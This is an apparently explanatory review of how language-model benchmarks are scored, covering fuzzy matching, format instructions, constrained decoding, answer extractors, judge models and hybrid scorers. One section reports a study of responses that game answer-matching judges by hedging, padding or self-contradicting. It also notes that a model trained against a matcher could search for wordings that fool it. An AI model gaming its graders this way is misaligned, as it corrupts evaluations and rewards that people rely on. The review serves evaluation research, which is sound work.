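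When each text has words that the other lacks, the function compares three strings: the shared words alone, the shared words plus the rest of the first text, and the shared words plus the rest of the second. It returns the highest similarity between any two of them. Working through some invented answers gives:

| Gold answer | Response | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| applicable | not applicable | 1.00 | Accept |
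| rs 5500 crore | rs 5400 crore | 0.92 | Accept |
| 30 days | 60 days | 0.86 | Accept |
| 30 days | no number of days is given | 0.73 | Accept |
| mandatory | compulsory | 0.42 | Reject |

The scorer accepts the first four responses, which are all wrong, and rejects the only correct one. In the fourth row, the shared word "days" alone is similar enough to "days 30" to pass, so any response that contains "days" would match. Raising the threshold to 0.80 would fix that row but not the three above it. The number rule would have caught the wrong amounts and dates, but the scorer applies it only if the fuzzy match fails.

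Pall chose the threshold after inspecting 20 borderline cases and also tried 0.65 and 0.80. Inspecting borderline cases would miss "not applicable", which is far from the threshold.

It isn't clear how many points such errors added. Depending on the model, the judge rejected between 2.8% and 13.5% of the responses that matching had accepted. Some of these may be false positives from fuzzy matching and others the judge's mistakes, and only reading them would show which. The same function also makes the procedure accept more answers than Pall suggests. In the paper's opening example, a model loses the point for writing "19,000 crore" when the gold answer is "Rs. 19,000 crore". Under the four rules as described, it would get the point, because every word of the response appears in the gold answer.

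Fuzzy matching suits long names and minor misspellings, where a small change in the text rarely changes the meaning. In short answers about rules, amounts and deadlines, a single word or digit often decides whether the answer is right. A scorer that uses fuzzy matching on such answers should first require the numbers to be equal and words such as "not", "no" and "except" to appear in both answers or in neither.

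## Experiments that change the format instruction

A new format instruction changes the responses themselves, unlike rescoring. A model that may write only "Final answer: 48" can get the sum wrong because it has no room to work it out. If the model must reply in JSON, it can get the sum right but leave off a bracket. In the formula for measured accuracy, the instruction can therefore change the true accuracy and both of the scorer's error rates at once. A ten-point drop could come from lost reasoning, unreadable answers or both. Separating these causes requires a scorer that ignores format or a count of unreadable responses, and preferably both.

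### Strict, soft and free prompts

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who rescored the responses of 36 models, also ran those models with their strict, soft and free prompts. These are some of the average accuracies, in percent:

| Benchmark | Strict: answer line only | Soft: reasoning, then answer line | Free: no format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.1 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| MATH | 49.3 | 60.2 | 57.3 |
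| AIME 2024 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 18.1 |
| MMLU | 59.4 | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| GPQA | 32.3 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| DROP | 48.4 | 60.2 | 64.5 |
| HotpotQA | 66.0 | 71.0 | 82.4 |

The appendix with these figures doesn't name the scorer, but the soft scores must come from Nemotron's labels and not from the pattern. The team also tested BLEURT, a measure of text similarity, as a judge. On GSM8K, BLEURT's verdicts matched Nemotron's labels on 26.4% of responses, which is exactly 100% minus the soft score. The two figures add up to within 0.3 points of 100% on all 15 benchmarks. BLEURT must have rejected nearly every response, so its agreement rate was the share that Nemotron had marked incorrect. The pattern can't have scored the free responses, which have no set answer line. The strict scores presumably come from Nemotron's labels too.

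Nemotron graded each answer on its meaning, not its format, which makes the table much easier to interpret. The strict and soft prompts specify the same last line and differ only in whether the model may reason first. Without that reasoning, scores fell by 30.5 points on GSM8K and by 2.6 on MMLU, where many questions test recall.

The soft prompt differs from the free prompt only in requesting an answer line. This request did not lower scores on GSM8K, and scores on the multiple-choice tests were slightly higher with it. On the four passage benchmarks, though, the free prompt scored 4.3 to 11.4 points higher. The soft prompt requires an exact span from the text, which could lead to worse answers, but the gap is smallest on DROP, where the answer is often a count that appears nowhere in the passage. Another possibility is that the judge was more likely to accept the longer answers that models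 give without a format limit.

The strict score on AIME looks too high. Few of these models could solve 18% of competition problems without writing out their reasoning, so many probably ignored the instruction and reasoned anyway. If so, the strict column understates how much accuracy a model would lose by following an answer-only rule.

Log-probability scoring did worse still, at 39.9% on MMLU. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues take this as a sign that the method limits the models' problem-solving. But the strict prompt also requires an answer without reasoning, and it scored 19.5 points higher, so much of the gap may come from how the method reads the probabilities, as in Verma's test with the chat template.

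### The dispute over format and reasoning

The argument over whether formats damage reasoning began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), in which Tam, Wu and colleagues compared free text with several degrees of format restriction. They concluded that strict formats can hinder reasoning but help with classification, where a short list of allowed answers prevents some errors. The most dramatic result was on Last Letter, where the model joins the last letters of four names, so "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives NRDN. Llama-3-8B scored about 70% in free text and under 10% in JSON mode.

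In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied for .txt, which develops Outlines, a library for restricted decoding. One of the JSON prompts behind the low score told the model to "use the tool" but didn't specify JSON, the required fields or a tool. Kurt also objected to the study's use of a second model, Claude 3 Haiku, to extract answers from free text. On one stored set of responses, the score was 35% with a strict pattern, 57% with Haiku and 61% with a set of looser patterns. Kurt wrote the looser patterns after reading the answers that the strict one had missed, so 61% may be too high.

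Kurt then ran Last Letter again, using the same prompt with and without enforcement. Enforcement raised accuracy from 66% to 68% in free text and from 73% to 77% in JSON. On 150 questions, those gains are three and six more correct answers, too few to show that enforcement helps. The JSON scores do show that using JSON doesn't have to lower accuracy to 10%. But Kurt's schema also required an answer of exactly four capital letters, which gave the model information about the answer as well as a format.

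### Asking for a format and enforcing it

Two studies from 2026 use better controls, and at first they seem to disagree. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. They requested JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, with and without enforcement, and gave credit for a correct answer even if the format was broken:

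| Condition | Valid format | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | Not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Requesting the format lowered scores by an average of 4.2 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 1.6. Some losses were larger. For JSON on MATH-500, for example, the request lowered the six models' average score by 6.6 points, and enforcement lowered it by another 4.3.

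Format instructions can turn correct answers wrong, probably in part because models write less working when they have to fill in a form. In about 110,000 paired responses, 71% of the formatted ones were shorter than the free-form ones. Correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most. Random sampling would have changed some answers anyway, but it wouldn't explain the link with length.

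Lee and colleagues also measured how much of the apparent loss came from scoring. When a program marked MATH-500, the formats seemed to lower scores by 10.1 points. With a model as judge, the drop was 6.6 points, so about a third of the apparent loss was scoring error, which an experimenter using only the program would have blamed on the models' reasoning. The program rejected answers that the judge accepted in 3.3% of free responses and 10.5% of Markdown ones.

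Three newer closed models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano) lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only requested a format. But GPT-5.4 nano lost 59.4 points on MATH-500 when XML was enforced, compared with 2.7 when the prompt only requested it. With XML enforced, it had filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." It gained 2.2 points with enforced JSON.

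Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement can't hurt if the prompt and expected format stay the same. Suppose the model has finished its reasoning and is about to write the correct answer, Y, one token at a time. Let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability that the model gives to the allowed tokens at each step. Enforcement removes the other tokens and divides by that total, so

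P(Y with enforcement) = P(Y without enforcement) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

At each step, the schema limits the model to allowed tokens, and each allowed token's probability is divided by Z, the total probability the model gave to those tokens. Z is never above 1, so this can't lower the probability of the correct answer, provided the schema permits that answer. For example, if Z is 0.8 at one step and 1 at the others, a 40% chance of writing the correct answer becomes 50% (0.4 / 0.8).

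The proof takes the reasoning as fixed, so it doesn't cover a schema that also contains the reasoning. The XML grammar that Lee and colleagues used on MATH-500, for example, doesn't allow the characters < and > in the reasoning, so a model can't write an inequality in the usual way. Five of the six open models lost more in XML with enforcement than without it, though the banned characters may not be the reason.

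The experiments by Nguyen and colleagues show large gains from enforcement, but most of these come from making answers readable. On GSM8K, they asked for a JSON object with a reason followed by an answer, and counted any other format as wrong. In this table, the third column of figures is the accuracy divided by the share of responses that the scorer could parse:

| Model | Parseable, JSON requested | Accuracy, JSON requested | Accuracy on parseable responses | Accuracy, JSON enforced |
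|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.2% | 0.0% | Too few | 86.7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 58.7% | 42.1% | 71.7% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 82.2% | 61.0% | 74.2% | 69.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 85.3% | 88.2% | 88.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% | 77.1% |

For most models the last two columns are nearly equal, so enforcement made more answers readable but hardly changed how often the readable ones were right. One common failure was valid JSON inside a Markdown code fence, the backticks that models often put around code. Gemma's zero may be largely due to these fences, which a scorer could remove with one line of code.

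The two studies' results agree more than their titles suggest. Nguyen and colleagues also let the models reason in free text and enforced JSON only on the answer. GSM8K scores were an average of 3.8 points lower across nine models when the reasoning was inside the JSON object, close to the 4.2-point loss that Lee and colleagues found from requesting a format. Both groups attribute most of the loss to what the prompt asks for and little to enforcement.

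Their Last Letter results also complicate Kurt's reply. With the schema enforced, Llama-3 8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned inside the JSON object and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first. Unlike the prompt Kurt criticised, this one named the fields, but it lacked the worked example that Kurt's own prompt included. Since the schema guarantees the format, these failures must be mostly wrong answers. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) identifies wrong answers in a valid schema as the main concern for small models.

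The 71.0% score is partly due to a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters. Enforcing only the JSON format left the score at 53.6%, the same as without enforcement. In one example, a model listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya", which the four-letter rule changed to "oyaa". The rule may be useful in a product, but it makes the test easier.

The 25-point loss Verma found when enforcing JSON on Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit the pattern. Asking for JSON without enforcing it changed three models' accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points, and enforcing it lowered gpt-oss-20b's by 4.4 points (a noisy estimate). The Llama model had scored well without enforcement, so the scorer could evidently parse most of its answers, leaving few for enforcement to recover. This explains why accuracy didn't rise, but not why it fell so far. Qwen3-8B also scored 27.2% in an early run, which Verma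 traced to reasoning that hit the token limit.

Enforcement seems to matter less for tasks that mostly involve copying information into fields. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), enforcement changed the accuracy of extracted values by −0.7 to +3.3 points in three models, on 115 items.

### Whether the reasoning field comes first

A model writes a JSON object from top to bottom, so if the schema puts the answer before the reasoning, the model has to answer before working anything out, much as it does under the strict prompt. Kurt, Lee and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues all put the reasoning first, and none tested the reverse order. The closest evidence is the 30.5-point gap on GSM8K between the strict and soft prompts. Putting the answer first could lower scores by a similar amount for models that do all their reasoning in the visible response.

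The order should matter much less if the model reasons before it starts the object. When Lee and colleagues turned on a separate thinking phase, requesting a format changed average accuracy by between −3 and +8 points, depending on the model and task. Without that phase, the change was between −11 and +3 points.

Another remedy is to let the model answer freely and then ask it to reformat the answer in a second call. This gave significantly better results than a single call in 42 of 72 comparisons and worse results in two. The reformatted answers sometimes scored higher than the free ones, by up to 8 points. Reformatting an answer can't make it more accurate, so either the models revised some answers or the scorer had missed some correct answers in the free text.

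### Training that teaches the format

When the score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model learns to write answers the scorer can parse as well as correct ones. For example, a model that solves 70% of problems scores only 49% if the scorer can't parse 30% of its correct answers. If training cuts that share to 5%, the score rises to 66.5%, even though the model still solves 70% of problems.

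In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven popular reinforcement learning papers for this kind of error. They found that most had reported much lower scores for the models before reinforcement learning than the models' makers or independent evaluators had. Possible causes included answer parsing, prompt format, sampling temperature and token limits.

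One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 28.8 points, rewarding only the right format raised it by 16.4, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. The paper reported a score of about 49% for the untrained model, but Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured 64.3% in a standardised evaluation. Adding 16.4 points to 49% gives 65.4%, about one point above the standardised score, so the low baseline could explain the whole gain from the format reward. It wouldn't alone explain the gain from rewarding correct answers, which brought the model to about 78%.

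This comparison mixes two evaluation set-ups. A reader of the post objected that a better set-up might also add 15 points to the trained model, leaving the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues agreed that every model should get the same evaluation, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers hadn't released the trained models. They maintained that if better settings alone can raise the score, a higher score after training isn't evidence of better reasoning. The reader concluded that the papers offered insufficient evidence, which fairly summarises what the baselines show.

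Learning the format also can't be the only explanation for gains from poor rewards, because the same rewards often failed to help Llama and OLMo models, which have formats to learn too. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links such conflicting results to how well the model already suits the task.

Later tests that score the same responses in two ways give more direct evidence of format learning. In both the theorem experiment by Zouak and colleagues and the MATH-500 test of training for shorter solutions, training greatly raised a model's score under a strict scorer but lowered it under a looser one. The strict scores alone would have looked like a large improvement in ability.

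### Whether format errors should count

Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, including JSON in a code fence. They acknowledge that this may seem harsh, but argue that the prompt specified a format. They also argue that a scorer that accepts fenced JSON should be paired with a schema that permits it. Otherwise, enforcing the schema would block responses that the scorer accepts, which would make the comparison unfair. The practical argument for strict scoring is that another program may have to read the output.

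Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it shouldn't affect scores for knowledge, mathematics or reading. Lee and colleagues take the same approach and report validity and accuracy separately.

Whether format errors count as wrong can determine whether enforcing a format appears to raise or lower accuracy. In the study by Lee and colleagues, enforcement raised OLMo-3 7B's share of valid responses from 39.3% to 91.2%, but its accuracy ignoring format errors fell from 64.2% to 61.0%, a loss of 3.2 points. If format errors count as wrong, the model scores at most 39.3% without enforcement and at least 52.2% with it, a gain of at least 12.9 points.

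Reporting mathematical accuracy and format compliance separately seems better for most benchmarks. Readers who need strict compliance can still see how often the model complied, but nobody can work out the model's mathematical ability from a combined score. A combined score is most justified when the benchmark uses the same prompt and parser as the intended application, and least justified when developers would enforce the schema anyway, because it then penalises errors that their users would never see.

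Reporting format and correctness separately doesn't remove the effect of the format instruction on the answer itself. Under the strict prompt, models lost 30.5 points on GSM8K even though the judge ignored format. Published scores should therefore include the exact format instruction and state whether the model could reason before answering.

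## Comparisons with human readers, and models used as extractors or judges

Most of the rescoring experiments took another model's labels as the truth, but Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, used human labels. They ran eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice benchmarks and drew 1,000 of the responses to MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. Four doctoral students read 400 responses each, including 200 that all four read. They saw the question, the options and the response, but not the gold answer or the model's name. For each response they recorded the letter they took to be the model's answer, or "no valid answer".

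The responses came in equal numbers from four prompts. The plain prompt gives only the question and options. The format prompt adds an instruction to answer exactly as "Answer: [label]". The reasoning prompt asks for reasoning first and then the same answer line. The examples prompt shows five answered questions.

### Agreement with people

Two readers who picked among four letters at random would still agree a quarter of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

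κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the share of responses on which two readers agree and P_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each reader uses each label. With four evenly used letters, agreement on 98% of responses gives a kappa of (0.98 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.973. Molfese and colleagues multiply kappa by 100:

| Compared with people | Plain | Format | Reasoning | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
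| 18 patterns | 90.7 | 97.9 | 84.3 | 97.3 |
| Log-probabilities | 74.7 | 94.1 | Not applicable | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 98.4 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.8 | 98.4 | 90.3 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 98.7 | 97.0 | 100.0 |

xFinder is a model trained to extract answers. With 250 responses per prompt, a kappa of 97.9 corresponds to about four disagreements and 84.3 to about 31.

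The patterns did worse under the reasoning prompt partly because its longer responses more often contained no usable answer. People found no valid answer in 29 of the 250 reasoning responses, compared with 5 under the format prompt. Of the 29, 11 were self-contradictory and 10 hit the 512-token limit. A missing format instruction doesn't explain the difference, because both prompts specify the same answer line.

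The scorer tries the 18 patterns in order, from "Answer: A" to a letter after the word "is", and keeps the first match. As printed, none of the patterns matches "The correct answer is: B" on a single line, because those with a colon after "is" require a line break.

### Whether reasoning seems to help

The choice of extractor changes what the experiment appears to show about prompts. These are the average accuracies of the eight models on all of MMLU-Redux, in percent:

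| Prompt | 18 patterns | xFinder |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.8 | 59.7 |
| Format | 57.7 | 57.9 |
| Reasoning | 57.6 | 60.3 |
| Examples | 60.3 | 60.7 |

Reasoning before the answer line raises models' scores by 2.4 points when xFinder extracts the answers, but doesn't raise them when the patterns do. The difference is largest for weaker models such as Llama-2-7B, which loses 5.4 points with the patterns and gains 0.4 with xFinder.

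Molfese and colleagues conclude that format constraints can hide models' abilities, especially in science and mathematics, where xFinder's scores were 2.5 points higher with the plain prompt than with the format prompt. Letting the model write freely barely affected accuracy on the humanities questions.

Some of the gain from reasoning may be an artefact of xFinder, though. Judging by its kappa, the larger version disagreed with people on about 8% of the reasoning responses, mostly by returning a letter where people had found no valid answer. If those letters were random, a quarter of them would match the gold answer, adding about two points, nearly the whole gain. The token limit has the opposite effect, since some of the responses it cut off would probably have ended in a correct answer.

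### How an extractor model works

A judge decides whether a response is correct, whereas an extractor only reports which answer the response gives. In *xFinder*, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained an extractor that takes the question, the response, the type of answer and the allowed answers, and returns one allowed answer or "no valid answer". The result is then compared with the gold answer in the ordinary way.

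The training set has 26,900 responses. GPT-4 labelled each one twice with different prompts, and people relabelled the mathematics questions and every response whose two labels differed. Yu and colleagues also reworded some answer sentences and added or removed options to keep the extractor from memorising phrases.

They then tested it on 4,482 responses to 11 unfamiliar tasks, with people's labels as the standard:

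| Method | Right answer extracted | Right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns from lm-evaluation-harness | 67.8% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4 | 69.6% | 84.2% |
| xFinder, 0.5 billion parameters | 93.4% | 97.5% |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.2% | 97.6% |

For GPT-4, the columns come from separate prompts, one for extracting and one for judging. The verdicts are more accurate than the extractions because many extraction errors don't change the score. If the model chose a wrong option and the scorer extracts a different wrong option, the response still gets zero.

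The test put the patterns at a disadvantage because the prompts didn't specify an answer format. When prompts did specify one, the harness extracted 81.1% of answers correctly. A pattern that suits the responses can do as well as the extractor. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the harness gave a score of 80.3% and xFinder 80.2%, while the patterns of a third toolkit, UltraEval, gave 2.2%. GPT-4's low scores also don't show how well current judges perform.

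### An extractor that answers the question itself

Molfese and colleagues tested whether xFinder reports only what a response contains. They gave it text that listed all the options and said that one of them was correct, without saying which. The right output is "no valid answer". On MMLU-Redux, with one wording of the text, the 8-billion-parameter version returned a letter in 58.9% of cases, and 68.2% of those letters were correct, so it had evidently solved many of the questions itself. A model whose responses never chose an option would therefore have scored about 40%.

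Under another wording, the smaller version returned a letter for 96.9% of texts, but only 23.1% of those letters were correct, about what guessing would give. A larger extractor may therefore be more dangerous here, because the letters it makes up are more often correct. These texts are artificial and few real responses look like them, so refusals and cut-off responses would be a more realistic test.

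### When the reasoning contradicts the letter

One response in the human-read sample concludes that most Venus figurines come from Europe, which is option A, and then ends "Answer: B. Africa". Exact match scores the B. The human readers had instructions to mark such a response as having no valid answer. A judge that reads the whole response might take Europe as the answer.

To measure how xFinder handles such cases, Molfese and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash change the stated answer in 1,000 responses and leave the reasoning alone. They also built 1,000 responses that argue for several answers in turn. These are the shares that each version marked as having no valid answer:

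| Type of response | xFinder, 8 billion | xFinder, 0.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning contradicts the stated answer | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| Several answers defended | 10.9% | 0.9% |

The first row is partly a disagreement about what counts as the answer. Yu and colleagues define it as the one stated after the reasoning, so xFinder should return a final letter even if the reasoning supports a different option. The result in the second row is harder to excuse, because several competing answers with no single conclusion should count as invalid under either definition.

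The human rule can only lower a score relative to scoring the stated letter, because it gives no point to a response that argues for a wrong option and then writes the correct letter. In the human-read sample, 23 of the 1,000 responses contained conflicting answers of some kind, and the rate was 4.4% among responses with reasoning. For these small models, the choice of rule could therefore change accuracy by at most 4.4 points under the reasoning prompt, and by less if some of the stated letters were wrong.

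Scoring the stated letter seems better when the benchmark asks for a final answer. A user or program would act on that letter, and inferring a different intention requires a judgement that two readers may not share. *StudyBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics problems, similarly instructs its judge to accept a correct final answer even if the reasoning was imperfect. If the aim is to test reasoning, the evaluator should count the contradictions separately.

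### Matching free text to a gold answer

If the model never sees the options, there is no chosen option to extract from its response. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, argue for withholding the options because they can reveal the answer. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the correct option without seeing the question, and it scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where random guessing would give about 10%.

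In answer matching, the tested model gets only the question and writes a free response. A second model, the matcher, gets the question, the response and the gold answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing. This is easier than judging without a gold answer, because the matcher doesn't have to solve the problem.

The study uses Scott's π to measure agreement, which has the same formula as kappa but computes chance agreement from the two graders' pooled label shares. Suppose 50% of responses are correct and a scorer agrees with the truth on 80% of them. Kappa is 0.60 whether the scorer accepts 50% or 70% of responses, but π is 0.60 at 50% and 0.58 at 70%.

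On the hardest MATH problems, with Math-Verify's verdicts as the standard, the results were:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 with the gold answer | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the gold answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 without the gold answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple-choice version of the same problems | 0.26 |

The gold answer mattered far more than the matcher's size. Math-Verify rejects some correct answers, so the top two figures measure agreement with Math-Verify, not necessarily accuracy.

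Two of the paper's authors graded by hand about 800 responses each from MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The larger recent matchers agreed with these graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Because the graders and the matchers both compared responses with the gold answer, their agreement doesn't show whether the gold answer is right.

The method also needs suitable questions, because many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options or have several correct answers. The comparison with people kept only 493 of the 800 MMLU-Pro questions that a model had already screened, and 126 of GPQA's 198. The remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics. On the GPQA questions that were kept, models scored more than 20 points lower than in multiple choice, and some changed rank. These changes reflect both a harder task and a different scorer.

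### Attempts to fool a matcher

Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could gain points with vague or overlong responses. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested three simple tactics: writing at greater length, offering several answers when unsure, and giving the correct answer first but contradicting it later. For the last tactic, the prompt supplied the correct answer. Two models responded to 3,367 questions from MMLU-Pro and 198 from GPQA. Those two models and two others served as matchers.

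An attack succeeded if the altered response scored higher than the same model's ordinary response. Hedging on GPQA succeeded in 0% to 9.4% of cases when the matcher could score only 0 or 1, and in 13.0% to 48.9% when it could give partial credit, though a rise of 0.1 was enough to count. These rates do not account for responses that lost points.

The paper concludes that the tactics usually lower scores and that the only exception was one small matcher, Gemma-2-2B, on GPQA. But its table shows that hedging raised the average score in 12 of the 32 comparisons on GPQA, including seven of the eight in which Qwen2.5-7B wrote the responses and the matcher gave partial credit. The gains were small, at most 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma-2-2B was also unreliable without any attack, and on some sets it accepted every response.

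The attacks used fixed prompts. A model trained against a matcher could search for whatever wording works, so these results are weak evidence that a matcher is safe as a training reward.

### Judge errors on short answers

Newer tests put numbers on both kinds of judge error. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, scored 998 answers to factual questions. Two people checked the facts behind 400 of them without seeing the gold answers. Scorers could give partial credit, so the table shows average scores:

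| Scorer | Average score of wrong answers | Average loss on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 |
| Gold answer appears in the response | 0.058 | 0.284 |
| Judge, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 |
| Judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 |
| Judge with retrieved facts | 0.073 | 0.082 |

The two columns are f and m in the formula for measured accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 80%, its measured accuracy would be 14.5% with exact match and 64.7% with the correct-or-incorrect judge. Exact match does so badly partly because many answers are full sentences. In a smaller pilot, it missed 42% of correct answers.

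Even the judges rejected many correct answers, because the lists of gold answers were incomplete or out of date. About 30% of the answers that the dataset marks incorrect were factually correct. A judge that follows the list will reject these however well it reads the response. Giving the judge facts from Wikipedia roughly halved these mistaken rejections, but this judge accepted wrong answers more often than the correct-or-incorrect judge did.

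*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a legal benchmark. People accepted 72.0% of GPT-4o's answers, while the judge accepted 62.1%. The judge rejected 15% of the answers that people accepted and accepted 3.2% of the answers that people rejected. Many of the answers it wrongly rejected were less specific than the gold answer.

Whole-number answers are much easier to score correctly. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, compared a GPT-5 judge with rules on 70,431 responses, and the two agreed on 99.31%. The judge was more lenient in 351 of the 483 disagreements. The comparison excludes the quarter of responses in which the rules found no answer, where a judge would be most useful.

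### Judges that overrule the gold answer

A judge can also know too much. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct gold answers with wrong ones and told 13 judges to grade against the replacement. Half of the responses agreed with it and half didn't, so random verdicts would be right 50% of the time. These are four judges' accuracies on science questions with randomly chosen replacements:

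| Judge | Original gold answer | Replaced gold answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The most common failure was rejecting a response that agreed with the replaced gold answer. More detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem. The drop was much smaller for GPT-5, and it was usually smaller when the replacement was plausible.

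The test is extreme, but benchmarks do contain wrong gold answers. On the rheumatic fever question in *AusClinBench*, exact match marked the outdated treatment correct every time. A judge might have marked the current one correct. That would be fairer on this question, but the score would then depend on the judge's knowledge, and nobody would learn that the gold answer needed correcting.

### Patterns first, then a judge

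Many evaluators combine the two methods: rules settle the easy cases and a judge reads the rest. The designs differ in which responses reach the judge:

| When the judge reads a response | False negatives it can repair | False positives it can repair |
|---|---|---|
| The rules found no answer | Extraction failures only | None |
| The rules rejected the answer | Any, if it sees the whole response | None |
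| The rules' confidence was low | Those with low confidence | Those with low confidence |

A last-letter rule extracts D from the earlier example, "The answer is (B). Options C and D ignore friction". Under the first design, the scorer has found an answer, so it compares D with the gold answer and never calls the judge. The model wrongly loses the point if the gold answer is B and wrongly gains it if the gold answer is D. This is why Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues recovered less than a fifth of the possible gain on multiple choice when they gave their trained judge only the extraction failures.

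The second design can restore the lost point, but only if the judge receives the full response, because the extracted D leaves out the B. The undeserved point remains whether the judge receives the full response or only the extracted letter.

*StudyBench* uses the second design, and its score depends heavily on the judge. On 6,720 answers from Qwen3-8B, the rules accepted 739, or 11.0%. The judge then accepted 1,753 of the 5,981 rejected answers, which raised the score to 37.1%. Most of these were equations in another form, values within tolerance or short phrases. *StudyBench* reports a precision of 1 for its rules, meaning that everything they accepted was correct, but this is an assumption because nobody checked the 739 answers. If the judge had the legal judge's 3.2% false positive rate, up to about 140 of the answers it recovered would be wrong.

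*Diagram-MMU* (2026), on scientific diagrams, uses the third design, and people checked both stages. They agreed with the rules on 99.2% of 130 answers and with the judge on 94.3% of 70. The kappa for the rules is still 0.000. This happens when one side gives every answer the same verdict, because the agreement expected by chance then equals the observed agreement. Kappa therefore can't show whether such a stage works, and the raw count of one disagreement in 130 is more informative.

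The second design also affects strong and weak models differently. A correct answer loses its point only if both stages reject it, but a wrong answer has two chances to be accepted. Suppose the rules have m at 20% and f at 2%, the judge has m at 10% and f at 3%, and their errors are independent:

| True accuracy | Rules alone | Judge alone | Rules, then judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64.4% | 72.6% | 79.4% |
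| 10% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 14.2% |

The hybrid is the most accurate of the three for the strong model and the least accurate for the weak one. In practice the errors probably overlap, because an oddly worded answer can make both stages fail, so the hybrid would recover less than this.

### Cost and repeatability

Applying rules first and sending a judge only what they reject saves little when the rules reject most answers. In *StudyBench*, 89% of the answers went to the judge. In *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), which covers financial spreadsheets, exact and fuzzy matching scored about half of the answers, and about 48% went to the judge.

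Grading with a model may be cheap. Yu and colleagues put the cost of processing 800 responses at $0.02 for their smallest extractor and about $5 for GPT-4 at 2024 prices. Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more in total than multiple choice, because generating responses costs far more than grading them and models write longer responses when given options.

When Feng and colleagues ran their judges twice on the same answers, the scores differed by an average of 0.016 to 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging several runs reduces this variation but not the judge's consistent errors. The least stable verdict was "cannot judge", and dropping the answers that received it would remove mostly correct ones (79% to 89%). Results are easier to reproduce with an open-weight judge at temperature zero than with a judge available only through a company's interface, which the company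 can withdraw.

Scoring without a judge can also produce errors. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a rule-based scorer in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* because judges can accept invalid answers. Their main finding is that models can solve every step of a problem and still fail it, which happened on 33% to 48% of the set, depending on the model. When they removed the problems that a model had flagged as scoring or format errors, the range fell to 24% to 37%.

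For whole numbers and single letters in a fixed format, rules cost less to run and a judge model adds little. For names, phrases and explanations, exact match marks so many correct answers wrong that a judge model given the gold answer is usually better, provided that someone has measured its errors on the models being tested. If a hybrid sends the judge only the answers that the rules reject, the hand-marked sample has to include answers that the rules accepted, because the judge never checks those.
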